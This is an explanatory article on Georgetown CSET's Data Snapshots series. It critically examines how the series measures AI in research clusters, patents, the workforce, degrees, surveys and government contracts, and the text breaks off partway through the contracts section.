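# CSET Data Snapshots: Georgetown's short data analyses of AI

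## What a Data Snapshot is and how the series developed

Data Snapshots are short web posts from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research centre at Georgetown University in Washington, D.C. Each one describes or briefly analyses a CSET dataset. CSET has published them since June 2021, mostly in small series. They cover AI research papers, companies, patents, workers, surveys and US government contracts. A typical snapshot has a few charts, and much of its text explains how CSET counted something.

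### CSET and its publication formats

CSET began in January 2019 as part of Georgetown's Walsh School of Foreign Service and launched publicly a month later with a $55 million founding grant. In a report on its first three years, CSET thanks Open Philanthropy, the William and Flora Hewlett Foundation, the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation and some anonymous donors, among others. New funding in August 2021 brought the total to more than $100 million through 2025. The centre studies AI, advanced computing and biotechnology, and writes for policymakers.

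Much of that work relies on data that CSET collects, licenses or translates. CSET's *Data* page lists a team of 12, including data scientists, software engineers and a translation manager, who maintain nearly 60 datasets. They clean and link records, build software that sorts papers by subject, and help run surveys. CSET publishes their results mainly as Data Briefs and Data Snapshots.

CSET introduces its snapshots with a stock sentence describing them as "informative descriptions and quick analyses that dig into CSET's unique data resources". Some are purely descriptive, such as the post explaining how CSET sorted the world's patents into groups. Others use the data to address a small question. Several end by inviting readers to email questions about the method, rather than with recommendations as a policy paper would.

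A Data Brief is longer than a Data Snapshot and argues for a finding. In June 2021, CSET published both formats on research clusters, which are groups of papers that cite one another more than they cite papers in other groups. CSET plots the clusters as dots on a chart called the Map of Science. The data analyst Autumn Toney wrote the first snapshot, *Creating a Map of Science and Measuring the Role of AI*. It explained what a cluster is, sorted the clusters into 11 broad areas of research and highlighted those where at least 10 percent of the papers concerned AI. It also advised analysts to use only clusters no more than 20 years old in which at least half the papers had been labeled as AI or not AI. It left the question of how to use the AI percentages meaningfully for later work.

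The Data Brief applied the clusters to a policy question, whereas the snapshot had mostly been a guide to a dataset. Toney and Flagg (2021), in *Comparing the United States’ and China’s Leading Roles*, started from the contest for leadership in science and technology and argued that a closer look at subsets of research can show what broad overviews of research output miss.

CSET then placed a download link to this brief beneath one snapshot after another, regardless of topic. The link usually reads "Download Related Data Brief", but beneath *AI-Supported COVID-19 Research* it reads "Download Full Report", even though it still leads to the comparison of American and Chinese research. A hurried reader could mistake the brief for the full version of the snapshot and attribute the findings of one to the other.

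An ordinary CSET blog post can contain as much data as a snapshot. In September 2026, for instance, Hanna Dohmen and Jacob Feldgoise updated their analysis of China's share of the market for chipmaking equipment with 2025 figures, and CSET filed the piece under "Blog". The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), the CSET project that publishes free tools and datasets, adds two more formats, which are interactive websites and blog posts that announce and explain them. On the Map of Science website, users pick the filters and draw their own conclusions. ETO's blog post *Chart the innovation landscape* introduced the Map of Patents, which displays the roughly 116,000 patent clusters that a Data Snapshot also describes.

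One dataset can appear as a snapshot, a brief, a tool and a blog post, and people often use "data snapshot" loosely for any short finding from CSET or ETO. The label at the top of the page identifies the format, which is worth checking because formats differ in how much method they explain and in whether their figures are meant to support a conclusion about policy.

### The series from 2021 to 2026

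The first series introduced the Map of Science. The opening post and the one that followed, *Coloring the Map of Science*, both appeared in June 2021. The next known instalments, both by Toney, are dated 14 July (on locating AI research in the map) and 28 July (on the growth of AI clusters) in CSET's *Reports* listing. CSET kept the two-week interval and later told readers of other series to check in every two weeks.

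Until October 2021, the public could see the map only through the pictures in the posts. CSET then opened an interactive version. *New Interactive Resource* (Price, 2021) relayed the announcement on 6 October, including CSET's suggestion that readers look to the snapshots for example analyses. A snapshot by Toney, CSET's *Map of Science Updates and User Interface Launch*, explained the site's 17 filters using a cluster of papers on malware detection. Later posts applied the map to particular subjects, such as COVID-19. The series ran to at least 13 snapshots.

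Ten more followed in 2022 on the Private-sector AI-Related Activity Tracker (PARAT), a public tool that ranks companies by their AI papers and patents. *Exploring CSET's PARAT* (Abdulla, 2022) opened this series on 16 February and *Previewing PARAT 2.0* (Toney, 2022) closed it on 22 June, an average of one post every two weeks. Posts in between looked at patents and at companies at different stages of growth. According to ETO's *Documentation* of the company dataset behind the tool, ETO last updated the data in October 2025 and archived the dataset on 11 May 2026.

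That summer, CSET published a short series of snapshots on the views of AI researchers and professionals, using some of the nine surveys it had run by the end of 2021. One, by Ronnie Kinoshita, is dated 17 August 2022 in CSET's *Reports* listing and covers what people with AI doctorates thought would help build the domestic talent pool.

Three series belong to 2023, at least in part:

- A three-part series on connections between research clusters. Its earliest instalment, *Keyword Cascade Plots*, dates from February, and CSET's *Autumn Toney* page lists all three parts among her work.
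- A five-part series on American degrees and credentials, which used data from the US Department of Education to fill out CSET's earlier work on the AI workforce.
- A short series on federal contracts, which used contract records from a joint project with Govini, a defence software company.

CSET's listings show the order of the last two series more clearly than their exact dates. Two contract snapshots appear on either side of a July 2023 Data Brief, with an instalment of the education series just below them, so the change from one series to the other probably came around the middle of that year. One other snapshot, on the workforce, doesn't belong to any series.

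The most recent series covers patent clusters, which are groups of inventions that CSET links through citations, similar wording and similar classification codes. In the first part, CSET explained how it built the clusters and promised a follow-up on medical research. In that second part, published on 7 August 2025, Katherine Quinn, Steph Batalis and Rebecca Gelles traced research funded by the US National Institutes of Health to patents. The third part, *Artificial Intelligence Patent Clusters*, followed in January 2026 and found that 26.5 percent of the clusters contain at least one AI patent.

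There is no sign of a newer snapshot. In September 2026, CSET's data page still featured the one from August 2025. That is weak evidence that the format has ended, since the page had not featured the January instalment either. CSET has never published snapshots on a regular schedule, and a long gap may mean only that the data team has been busy working on tools.

Several snapshots compare the United States and China, usually in passing. The June 2021 post on colouring the map showed American papers dominating more clusters in medicine and social science, and Chinese papers dominating more in engineering, materials science and physics. CSET's *Examining Patent Data in PARAT* (2022) counted 57 companies with more than 100 AI patents, 33 of them American and 13 Chinese, but added that the American lead might simply reflect the number of American companies in the tracker. CSET's *Exploring the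 Company Stage of Development Feature in PARAT* found that 53 percent of the tracker's Chinese companies were in mid-stage growth, against 21 percent of the American ones, and warned that its list does not represent all AI companies. In one cluster in the COVID-19 post, India leads and both the United States and China trail far behind.

None of the known snapshots is about semiconductors. The closest is the AI patent post, which includes as an example a cluster on neuromorphic hardware (chips whose circuits imitate neurons) in which IBM and Qualcomm hold the most patents. CSET publishes its work on the chip industry as reports and blog posts.

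### The merged corpus

The snapshots on research papers draw on a single database, which CSET built by combining several others and removing the duplicates. Its full name is the Merged Academic Corpus, usually shortened to "merged corpus". Licences from commercial suppliers prevent CSET from releasing it, so outsiders can examine it only through ETO's tools and documentation. The survey, education and contract snapshots use other data, so nothing below applies to them.

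The corpus has changed a good deal since the first snapshot. In June 2021 it drew on four sources: Web of Science, Digital Science, Microsoft Academic Graph and the Chinese National Knowledge Infrastructure (CNKI), a large Chinese database of journals and other scholarly writing. CSET estimated that together they held about 90 percent of the world's scientific literature. By October CSET had added arXiv, a preprint server, and Papers with Code, a site for machine learning research. It had also added dissertations and conference papers from CNKI, which roughly doubled the number of Chinese publications. CSET then put the corpus at more than 260 million documents. The map's 123,000 clusters included only about half of them, 130 million papers.

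Today's corpus is larger and has five sources. ETO's *Documentation* of the corpus lists them as The Lens, arXiv, Papers with Code, Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, and gives a total of over 280 million articles. ETO's *Documentation* of the Map of Science gives over 287 million. CNKI is no longer a source. ETO explains that it and many other organisations outside China have lost access to many China-based journals, which earlier versions of the corpus covered better, and it advises users to take particular care with any figure about Chinese authors, funders or institutions. The change log lists new underlying sources in November 2023 but gives no date for the loss of the Chinese material.

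The total doesn't show this loss because the corpus grew at the same time, but the loss could greatly affect comparisons between countries. Daniel Chou's July 2022 Data Brief *Counting AI Research* included Chinese-language publications and, according to CSET's summary, found that China's lead in AI research output is greater than many English-language sources suggest. A corpus without those journals will tend to understate that lead.

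Merging databases creates a problem of its own, since a paper that appears in four of them would count four times. CSET first strips accents, punctuation, spaces and the like from every title and abstract. It sets aside any record whose title, abstract or DOI (the standard identifying code for a paper) occurs more than ten times, because these tend to be generic entries that produce false matches. It then treats two of the remaining records as the same article if they meet any one of three conditions:

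- They agree on at least two of these: title, abstract, list of references, DOI.
- They agree on one of those, and also on either the year or the authors' last names.
- They have the same year, and a digital fingerprint of their titles and abstracts is almost identical.

CSET chose these rules after testing variants on pairs of records that people had checked by hand. The rules work less well on incomplete records, which are common. Abstracts are missing from 51 percent of the articles, and 21 percent list no author. If one database gives a paper's title in Chinese and another gives it in English, the rules have to match the records on other details they share, and if they fail, the paper appears in the corpus twice.

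Other gaps affect counts by country. CSET assigns a paper to a country based on its authors' organisations, but 28 percent of the distinct organisations in the corpus have no country listed. Data for the most recent two years may be materially incomplete because suppliers take time to add new papers. The corpus also excludes unpublished research, which includes much military and commercial work, and ETO says it cannot tell how much exists.

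The early snapshots are hard to check against the present tools. CSET rebuilt the clusters in August 2021 and renumbered them, so the numbers in *Defining Computer Vision, Natural Language Processing, and Robotics Research Clusters* no longer match the map, according to a note on the post. ETO has since replaced the clusters again, and its *Big changes to the Map of Science* says that the new set of nearly 92,000 does not correspond one-to-one with the old. A Chinese share from a 2021 snapshot and one from today's map are therefore based on different clusters from different sources. If the share has fallen, the missing journals are the first explanation to consider.

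## How the snapshots measure AI in research papers and patents

In 2021, CSET measured AI's place in science by sorting the world's papers into clusters according to their citations and labelling individual papers as AI or not AI. It used these labels to calculate each cluster's AI share, the percentage of its papers that concern AI. Most of the Map of Science snapshots rely on that percentage, and the newest patent snapshot uses a similar measure.

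### Grouping papers by citation

The snapshots describe the grouping in a sentence or two. Rahkovsky, Toney and colleagues (2021) describe it in full in *AI Research Funding Portfolios and Extreme Growth*. The team had 237.6 million documents after removing duplicates, and built a network from the 54.7 million that cited at least one other paper and had been cited at least once. The Leiden algorithm split this network into groups whose members cite one another more than chance would predict, and the team tuned it to produce groups of several hundred papers. Groups with fewer than 50 papers changed from run to run, so the team dissolved them, which left 126,915 clusters. The team then placed most of the leftover papers, including recent ones that nobody had cited yet, in the clusters they shared the most links with. This brought the clusters to 104.9 million papers in total, or about 830 each.

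A paper can join a cluster only if the database records its references or citations to it. The database captured these links better for some languages than others. About 58 percent of the documents with English titles ended up in a cluster, compared with 34 percent of those with Chinese titles.

Aiken, Dunham and colleagues (2024) acknowledge in *Identifying Emerging Technologies in Research* that CSET's citation clusters "do not neatly correspond to specific topics". As a check, CSET looked at review articles, which usually survey one subject, and found that on average only 24 percent of a review's references were in the same cluster as the review.

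### Labelling papers as AI

Researchers don't agree on what counts as AI, so CSET relied on the judgement of people who post papers on arXiv. They choose subject tags for their own papers, and editors check the tags. In *Identifying the Development and Application of Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Text*, Dunham, Melot and Murdick (2020) treated six of these tags as AI: artificial intelligence, machine learning, computer vision, natural language processing, multi-agent systems and robotics. They trained a classifier to predict from a paper's title and abstract whether it would carry one of the six. The classifier uses SciBERT, a language model already trained on a large body of scientific text.

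Dunham and colleagues tested the classifier on arXiv papers it had not seen. Of the papers it labelled AI, 83 percent had an AI tag (its precision), and it found 85 percent of the papers that had one (its recall). A list of 100 keywords that CSET wrote by hand had 76 percent precision but only 43 percent recall.

The snapshots used a slightly narrower definition. CSET counted a paper as AI if the classifier tagged it as artificial intelligence, machine learning or multi-agent systems. CSET also used separate classifiers for vision, language and robotics. A robotics paper could therefore miss the AI label, although Rahkovsky and colleagues describe such cases as rare. The published scores of 83 and 85 percent are for the six-tag version.

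The classifier works only on English text, and CSET applied it only to papers from 2010 onward. For Chinese-language papers, CSET used a keyword search, which counted a paper as AI if it contained any term from a list of Chinese AI phrases. Keyword search had missed more than half of the AI papers in the English test. Two years later, CSET's *Identifying AI Research* (Schoeberl, Toney and Dunham, 2023) still recommended the classifier for English text and keywords for Chinese. On its web page for that brief, CSET says it did not directly test the Chinese search on Chinese-language papers. AI shares are therefore least certain in clusters with many Chinese-language papers.

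The choice of method changes which papers count as AI research, even when the totals are similar. Schoeberl and colleagues ran four methods over 72 million papers. A classifier found 2.7 million AI papers and a keyword search found 2.5 million, but only half of the classifier's papers were also in the keyword results. Sorting papers by field of study also found 2.7 million, while counting every paper in clusters with an AI majority found 1.7 million. Together, the four methods found five million papers, of which about 595,000 appeared in all four sets of results.

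Papers from leading AI conferences were a harder test, since a good method should find nearly all of them. The classifier found 81 percent, the clusters 76 percent, keywords 50 percent, and fields of study 44 percent. The classifier had an advantage because its training data included many of the same papers.

CSET has since improved the classifier. By 2023, a version built on SPECTER, another language model for scientific text, had reached 89 percent precision and 87 percent recall on arXiv. According to ETO, any paper with a vision, language or robotics label now also gets the AI label, so today's definition is broader than the one in the 2021 snapshots. However, the arXiv tags may not be the best training data. In *AI on AI* (2024), a classifier trained on labels assigned by GPT chatbots reached 82 percent accuracy, nine percentage points higher than one trained on arXiv tags.

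### AI shares and the choice of threshold

CSET keeps only clusters that are no more than 20 years old and have labels for at least half their papers. These filters remove the clusters whose AI share would mean least, but the share can still be too low in the remaining clusters because CSET describes it as a percentage of all papers in the cluster, labelled or not. For example, half of a cluster's papers might have labels, and 6 percent of all its papers might be marked as AI. If the unlabelled half resembles the labelled half, the real share is 12 percent, and the cluster belongs in a higher category.

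In *Locating AI Research in the Map of Science*, CSET sorted the remaining clusters into seven bins by AI share. It found at least one AI paper in 47 percent of them, but 72 percent of those had an AI share of 5 percent or less. So only about 13 percent of all the remaining clusters exceeded 5 percent (28 percent of 47 percent). Many of the clusters with lower AI shares may count as containing AI only because of a handful of papers, and some may contain no AI research at all, since roughly one in six of the classifier's AI labels was wrong even on arXiv.

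CSET then worked out how many of the clusters in each bin belonged to computer science:

| AI share of cluster | Clusters in computer science | CSET's label |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2% | No AI research |
| Above 0%, up to 5% | 10% | Limited contribution of AI research |
| Above 5%, up to 10% | 40% | Limited contribution of AI research |
| Above 10%, up to 25% | 59% | Cross-disciplinary AI research |
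| Above 25%, up to 50% | 82% | Cross-disciplinary research with significant AI contributions |
| Above 50%, up to 75% | 95% | Advanced AI research |
| Above 75% | 99% | Advanced AI research |

CSET read the middle column as a guide to how much applied work a threshold would exclude. Later snapshots mostly used a 10 percent threshold, where computer science first becomes the majority but other fields still supply 41 percent of the clusters. This threshold is a practical choice that the data don't require. The trend in the column also partly reflects how the classifier was trained. Its training relied almost entirely on arXiv's computer science tags, so it was likely to find the most AI in computer science.

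A higher threshold mostly excludes research that uses AI for something else. One social science cluster of 245 papers, on how marketing affects consumer choice, fell in the 10–25 percent bin, so a 25 percent threshold would exclude it. A medical cluster of 755 papers on detecting skin cancer from images had an AI share above 50 percent and would remain. Readers can't look up either cluster by its printed number because CSET renumbered the map in August 2021.

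The totals depend heavily on the threshold. At 10 percent, CSET counted 7,397 AI clusters in February 2021. Almost half of those had a share below 25 percent, so a 25 percent threshold leaves about 4,100. Rahkovsky and colleagues required more than 50 percent and at least 20 recent papers, and found 600. A writer could accurately report that AI appears in 47 percent of research clusters, or that less than half a percent are AI clusters (600 out of 126,915). The two percentages don't have exactly the same base, but most of the hundredfold difference comes from how an AI cluster is defined.

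CSET also gives a cluster the finer label "computer vision", "natural language processing" or "robotics" if at least 25 percent of its papers are about AI and at least 25 percent are about that subject. If more than one subject qualifies, CSET uses the one with the largest share. For example, it labels one cluster on visual navigation "robotics" because 53 percent of the papers concern robotics and 52 percent concern computer vision.

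ETO's current map still uses the 10 percent threshold, but ETO now calculates the share from only the past five years of papers. An old cluster whose papers have recently begun to focus on AI can therefore meet the threshold today even if it would have missed it in 2021.

### Growth and forecasts

In CSET's *Measuring AI RC Growth* (RC stands for research cluster), Toney compared past growth with predicted growth. She found 50,076 clusters that had grown by at least 8 percent a year over the previous three years, but only 4,187 that CSET's model predicted would do so over the next three. Clusters with more than 10 percent AI papers made up 8 percent of the first group (4,124) and 14 percent of the second (597).

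The drop from 50,076 to 4,187 doesn't mean that CSET expected science to slow down. As Rahkovsky and colleagues explain, the forecast concerns a cluster's share of world research, which has to grow faster than science as a whole. It also covers only clusters with at least 20 papers in the latest 12 months. The model gives each of these a score:

score = 0.473 × paper youth + 0.292 × growth stage + 0.113 × leading venues + 0.1 × citation youth

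Paper youth is the average of 1/(age + 1) across the cluster's papers, so new papers raise it most. Growth stage is 1/(1 + years since the cluster's share of world research peaked). Leading venues is the logarithm of the number of papers in 250 top journals and conferences. Citation youth measures how recent the articles citing the cluster's papers are. The model puts all four on a common scale, then adds them.

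Rahkovsky and colleagues tested the model on three past periods. They scored it by dividing the correct forecasts by the sum of correct forecasts, false alarms and missed cases, and the average was 0.17. For AI clusters, the scores averaged 0.19 and ranged from 0.08 to 0.43. If the model flags as many clusters as take off, a score of 0.17 means that about 29 percent of its flags are right. Random guessing would be right about 4 percent of the time, so the model is useful for listing candidates, but most of them won't take off. Rahkovsky and colleagues also flagged only 2,000 clusters, compared with 4,187 in the snapshot, though both used the 8 percent threshold. ETO still shows forecasts from this model on the map.

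### Patent clusters

An inventor may apply to patent the same invention in several countries, so counting patent documents would count some inventions many times. CSET grouped its 130 million patents into 70 million patent families, using identifiers from the European database PATSTAT. It then linked families by their citations, the wording of their titles and abstracts, and the descriptions of their classification codes, which patent offices assign by type of technology.

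A multilingual language model turned the text into lists of numbers so that a computer could compare patents written in different languages. A clustering algorithm then sorted the patent families into 116,370 clusters, with an average of about 600 families in each.

The clusters include applications that patent offices have not granted and may never grant. ETO includes them because they show what organisations are working on at an earlier stage, but this means a patent cluster measures commercial effort more than proven invention.

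CSET identifies AI patents mainly by their classification codes, sometimes with keywords, using a method developed with the firm 1790 Analytics. It doesn't use its arXiv classifier for patents. In January 2026, CSET reported that 30,841 patent clusters, or 26.5 percent, contained at least one AI patent. Comparing this with the 47 percent for research clusters doesn't show that AI has spread further in science than in industry, because the two figures are based on different definitions of AI and clusters of different sizes.

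A cluster of 600 patent families can also easily contain "at least one" AI patent. If AI patents were scattered at random across clusters of that size, only one family in 2,000 would need to be about AI for 26.5 percent of the clusters to contain one. The figure is therefore weak evidence of how deeply AI has entered those technologies. The other 73.5 percent is more informative, because so many clusters of this typical size would not lack AI patents unless those patents were bunched together. Some of that bunching comes from the method, because CSET uses classification codes both to find AI patents and to build the clusters.

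The 26.5 percent includes clusters with very different AI shares. Among CSET's examples, a cluster of 490 patents on editing the genes of soybeans and other crops has an AI share of 5 percent or less. A cluster of 3,424 patents on detecting when people fall is in the 10–25 percent range, and one of 2,717 patents on finding nodules in lung images is in the 50–75 percent range. The AI filter on ETO's Map of Patents requires an AI share of at least 10 percent, so it would leave out the crop cluster, which the snapshot's headline figure includes.

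The authors offer two explanations for a low AI share. AI may be new to the field, or it may be one of several ways to do the job and never become the main one. Only the first suggests that the share will rise. Checking whether it has risen would require comparing older and newer patents within a cluster, but the snapshot gives only one share per cluster, covering all years. ETO's map wouldn't show this either, since it covers the clusters at a single point in time and ETO did not design it to trace how a field has changed.

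### Tracing NIH-funded research into patents

CSET's August 2025 snapshot, *The NIH's Impact on Research and Innovation*, used both kinds of cluster to study public funding. Quinn, Batalis and Gelles started from the public list of papers and patents produced with grants from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and located them on the two maps.

The more than 3 million papers make up about 1 percent of the merged corpus but appear in 44,000 research clusters, roughly half of the total. In medicine, 92 percent of clusters contain at least one of these papers, and in biology and chemistry 71 percent do. NIH grants also led directly to more than 84,000 US patents, which belong to about 33,000 families in 4,700 clusters. Those clusters are 4 percent of all patent clusters, but 51 percent of those in pharmaceuticals and 59 percent of those in biotechnology.

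Another measure of NIH's reach is the share of patent clusters that cite a research cluster containing NIH-funded work. That share is 39 percent overall, 97 percent in pharmaceuticals and 93 percent in biotechnology.

CSET makes the reach of NIH funding sound more surprising than it is by contrasting the 1 percent of papers it supported with the half of the research landscape they are linked to. Three million papers spread evenly would put more than 30 in every cluster on the map, so finding them in only half shows that NIH funding is concentrated, as one would expect from a medical agency. The 39 percent figure relies on an even looser link. A patent cluster qualifies if one of its patents cites any paper in a research cluster that contains NIH-funded work, even if the cited paper had no NIH funding. Since half of all research clusters contain such work, a patent cluster that cites papers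 from five clusters chosen at random would qualify 97 percent of the time.

The snapshot's main case, the diabetes and weight-loss drugs known as GLP-1 agonists, has the same weakness. Ozempic, Wegovy, Mounjaro and Zepbound earned more than $41 billion in 2024, and none of them has an NIH-funded patent. Their patent cluster contains 2,818 families, of which 22 had NIH funding. The cluster cites papers from 2,405 research clusters, and 96 percent of these contain NIH-funded work, compared with 92 percent of medical clusters in general. NIH supports so much medical research that almost any drug would show a similar link.

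This shows that the method can't separate research that a drug depended on from research that was merely nearby, not that NIH money was unimportant to these drugs. The direct figures, such as the 51 percent of pharmaceutical clusters with an NIH-funded patent, are better evidence. According to CSET's *Government-Funded Research Seeds Entire Industries. What Would Be Lost Without It* (2026), the authors wrote in Barron's in May 2026 about proposed cuts to NIH, arguing that the research it backs is fundamental to medical innovation.

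### Changes to the clusters since the snapshots

Since December 2025, ETO has listed similar titles and abstracts, as well as citations, as links between papers in CSET's research clusters. Two papers can now share a cluster without any citation connecting them. This brings the paper method closer to the patent method and should help with papers whose references are hard to match. It also means that today's research clusters are defined differently from those the 2021 snapshots counted.

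Between major rebuilds, ETO adds new papers to existing clusters but does not create or delete clusters, so papers from a new field go into old clusters until the next rebuild.

In April 2026, ETO added a title and a short summary to each cluster. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Preview writes them from the cluster's subjects, its keywords and the titles of its ten most central documents. ETO then uses a second prompt to reword the summary and keep it short and neutral. The model isn't given the other papers, so a summary may describe the centre of a mixed cluster well and miss the rest. ETO checks some summaries by hand and warns that others may contain invented details.

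ETO published the cluster dataset for download in July 2026, including the papers and patents in each cluster. The listed contents don't include AI shares, but CSET separately publishes its technology labels for papers in OpenAlex. Outsiders should now be able to combine the two to calculate AI shares for many of the clusters, at whatever threshold they prefer.

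## How the snapshots measure AI workers, expert opinion and government contracts

CSET can sort papers and patents by their content, but it had no comparable record of what individual workers do, so its workforce snapshot counted everyone in a list of occupations. Using the Census Bureau's American Community Survey, CSET found that 10.4 percent of US workers were in AI occupations in 2022, up from 8.9 percent in 2018. It called the analysis preliminary.

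### Who counts as an AI worker

Gehlhaus and Mutis (2021) had drawn up the list for *The U.S. AI Workforce*. They searched the Labor Department's descriptions of occupations for keywords, which included "machine learning" but also "data", "product" and "test", and then reviewed the results by hand. They kept 54 occupations and sorted them into four groups:

| Group | Who it includes | Examples | Workers in 2018 |
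|---|---|---|---|
| Technical Team 1 | People in occupations that do technical AI work, or could move sideways into it | Software developers, statisticians | 4.8 million |
| Technical Team 2 | People with related skills who could do technical work on an AI team, perhaps after a little training | Mechanical engineers, economists | 3.0 million |
| Product Team | People whose work complements the technical work of developing a product | Project managers, graphic designers, aircraft mechanics | 4.4 million |
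| Commercial Team | People who help an organisation expand, market or buy AI | Marketing managers, purchasing agents | 1.9 million |

Gehlhaus and Mutis wanted to measure the total pool of possible talent, so they counted every worker in each occupation they included, while acknowledging that many don't work on AI. Their total of 14 million includes 312,220 data entry keyers and 185,810 aircraft mechanics. The mechanics qualified because, with minor training, they could build or repair machines that use AI.

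CSET was less careful in the snapshot. Technical Team 1 and the Product Team made up more than half of the total, and CSET concluded that most of the AI workforce was "actively working in AI or supporting AI product development", which occupation codes can't show. The rise from 8.9 to 10.4 percent means only that the 54 occupations grew faster than employment as a whole. The Commercial Team grew most, by 27 percent, and the Product Team least, by 15 percent. A company that hires more marketing managers raises the overall share even if it has nothing to do with AI.

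In June 2026, CSET published a much narrower count. Subbu Rathinam and Kinoshita (2026) argue in *Identifying the AI Development Workforce* that methods based on occupations or listed skills can overestimate the AI workforce because they mix people who build AI with people who use it in other jobs and people whose work it may change. The new definition covers only jobs that require specialised AI knowledge or skills and contribute directly to the technical development of AI systems. CSET explained in April 2026 that a project manager on a technical AI team counts, but a cloud database administrator does not. Subbu Rathinam and Kinoshita estimate that about 519,000 people in the United States, or 0.3 percent of employed workers, held such jobs in March 2026.

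The fall from 10.4 to 0.3 percent reflects changes in both CSET's definition and its data. The new estimate uses job postings and online worker profiles from Lightcast, a labour market data company. The old definition, applied to the same profiles, gives nearly 28 million workers, about 54 times as many as the new one. That ratio is the fairer measure of the effect of the new definition. The difference between this 28 million and the earlier 14 million isn't evidence of growth since 2018, because the two figures come from different sources.

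To reach the 519,000 figure, CSET first trained a classifier to recognise AI development jobs from the title and text of a posting. Experts labelled 1,023 postings by hand, and the team wrote more than 60 rules, some of them prompts for language models, to label another 50,000 for training. The classifier was right on 99 of 108 test postings. However, 45 of those 108 were AI development jobs, whereas the classifier gave that label to only 0.3 percent of the full 484.6 million postings. If it wrongly flagged one ordinary posting in every thousand, nearly 485,000 of the 1.6 million it found would be errors, and a test of 108 postings is too small to rule that out.

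CSET then multiplied each occupation's share of AI development postings by the number of people employed in it. For data scientists, that share was 52 percent of postings since 2010. This step assumes that existing jobs resemble advertised ones, which the authors say nobody has tested directly for AI roles. If employers are adding AI work mainly through new hires, the estimate is too high.

Despite these uncertainties, the narrower figure better estimates how many people build AI. The older one is still useful for estimating how many might be retrained to do so. CSET has already switched to the narrower count in PATHWISE, its public tool for tracking technology workers by US region, according to the Emerging Technology Observatory's *Updates to PATHWISE, our emerging technology talent tracking tool*.

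### Degrees and short credentials

The five education snapshots also define AI broadly. They use the Integrated Postsecondary Education Data System (IPEDS), the Department of Education's database on colleges, and generally count computer science, bioinformatics, computer and electrical engineering, nanotechnology and cybersecurity as AI-related. CSET added data science and human-computer interaction majors that entered IPEDS after 2020. A computer science graduate therefore counts even without having taken an AI course. CSET points out that a sociology student who builds quantitative models may be better prepared for an AI career than an analytics student who mostly learned spreadsheets.

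The snapshots give these changes in the number of AI-related awards per year:

| Award | Change, 2011–2021 |
|---|---|
| Certificate, under one year | +118% |
| Certificate, under two years | −16% |
| Associate degree | −19% |
| Award, under four years | +5% |
| Bachelor's degree | about +120% |
| Master's degree | about +120% |
| PhD | +33% |

The degree snapshot also gives a growth rate of about 5 percent a year, which doesn't fit the table. Growth of 120 percent over ten years is about 8 percent a year. The fourth snapshot in the series repeats the 120 percent figure for bachelor's degrees, so that figure is safer to cite.

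Overall, AI-related awards below the bachelor's level rose by nearly 15 percent, compared with 2 percent for such awards in all fields. CSET suggests that some students who would once have taken an associate degree now choose a bachelor's degree, a short certificate or a private bootcamp. IPEDS doesn't cover bootcamps, so its data can't show whether this explanation is correct.

The universities that award the most AI-related bachelor's degrees are mostly large public or online institutions. Western Governors University, which teaches online, awards the most, and the University of Phoenix and the University of Maryland Global Campus are also in the top ten. Private universities such as Carnegie Mellon and New York University appear more often in the top ranks for master's degrees. For doctorates, eight of the top ten are also among the 20 best computer science departments in CSRankings, which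 ranks them by faculty and research papers. CSET ranks universities by the number of degrees they award, not the quality of those degrees. Not every degree adds a worker to the field, since many Western Governors students are earning a qualification in a profession they already practise.

Three snapshots in the series look at who earns AI-related degrees. *The Glass Classroom* reports that men earned five AI-related bachelor's degrees for every one earned by women in 2011, and four for every one in 2021. The gap in numbers still grew, from 44,716 degrees a year to 84,064, because the total number of degrees roughly doubled. *A Byte Out of the Gap* reports that Black students' share of AI-related bachelor's degrees fell from over 9 percent to 7.5 percent, even though the number they earned rose by 76 percent. Their share of PhDs rose from 2 to 3 percent.

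CSET's *Expanding the Reach* found that historically Black colleges and universities awarded 15 percent of Black students' AI-related bachelor's degrees in 2021, down from about 21 percent a decade earlier. Their share of Black students' AI-related PhDs fell to 6 percent, or about ten of the 159 awarded that year, so a few more or fewer graduates would change the percentage noticeably.

### What AI experts told CSET

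In 2019 and early 2020, CSET surveyed people who had recently earned AI doctorates at leading American universities, and 254 replied. A 2022 snapshot reported the results of one question that CSET had left out of its earlier briefs because fewer people had answered it. CSET had asked a random half of respondents to rank five resources a country needs to build its AI talent pool. Seventy-seven percent ranked a strong university and research ecosystem first or second, compared with the 40 percent expected if people had ranked the five at random.

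Half of 254 is 127, so at most about 127 people answered. The usual 95 percent margin of error is then:

1.96 × √(0.77 × 0.23 ÷ 127) ≈ 0.073

That is roughly 7 percentage points either way, or a range of 70 to 84 percent. The preference for universities is clear even at the bottom of the range.

The comparison between academia and industry is less certain. More than 75 percent of academics put government research funding in their top three, compared with 50 percent of private sector respondents. For a strong private sector ecosystem, the figures were 46 and 71 percent. CSET says the average rankings of both resources differed significantly between the two groups. But 54 percent of all respondents worked in academia and 38 percent in the private sector, so a random half would contain only about 69 academics and 48 people from industry. With groups that small, each 25-point gap has a margin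 of error of about 17 points, so the true gap could be anywhere from 8 to 42 points. The two gaps are also not independent, because ranking one resource higher means ranking another lower.

These margins of error account only for chance variation. Aiken, Dunham and Zwetsloot emailed 2,325 people for *Career Preferences of AI Talent* (2020), and 11 percent responded. Academics were probably overrepresented, since CSET's study of careers found only 34 percent of such graduates in academia and 60 percent in the private sector. The imbalance matters most for questions on which the two groups disagree. Weighting academics and industry workers by their shares in the careers study would lower support for government funding by about 6 percentage points.

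CSET presented the rankings as further evidence for its workforce recommendations. They are better evidence of what AI researchers value than of what works, because people who have just spent years at top research universities might be expected to rate such places highly.

The next snapshot, *DOD and the U.S. Tech Sector Relationship*, compared two surveys about working with the US Department of Defense (DOD). In CSET's survey of 164 AI professionals, 38 percent felt positive about working on defence projects and 40 percent felt neutral. CSET concluded that most were willing, which is true only if the neutral group counts as willing. The other survey, by the RAND Corporation, asked 1,178 software engineers how comfortable they were with various military uses of AI, and 71 percent were uncomfortable with AI using lethal force unsupervised. The response rates were only 1.4 percent for CSET's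 survey and 1.1 percent for RAND's. The two surveys broadly agree, but this is limited evidence that their results are accurate, because people with strong views may have been more likely to respond to each. The last snapshot in the series mostly previewed surveys that CSET was planning.

### Searching government contracts

For the two contract snapshots, CSET searched records supplied by Govini for exact words. In the first, CSET looked for three kinds of software that reduce the work or skill needed for programming:

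- "Automated generation" software automatically analyses or develops data systems. CSET found 17 contracts and noted that the term does not mean generative AI.
- "Low-code" systems replace much of the programming with a simpler interface. CSET found 20 contracts.
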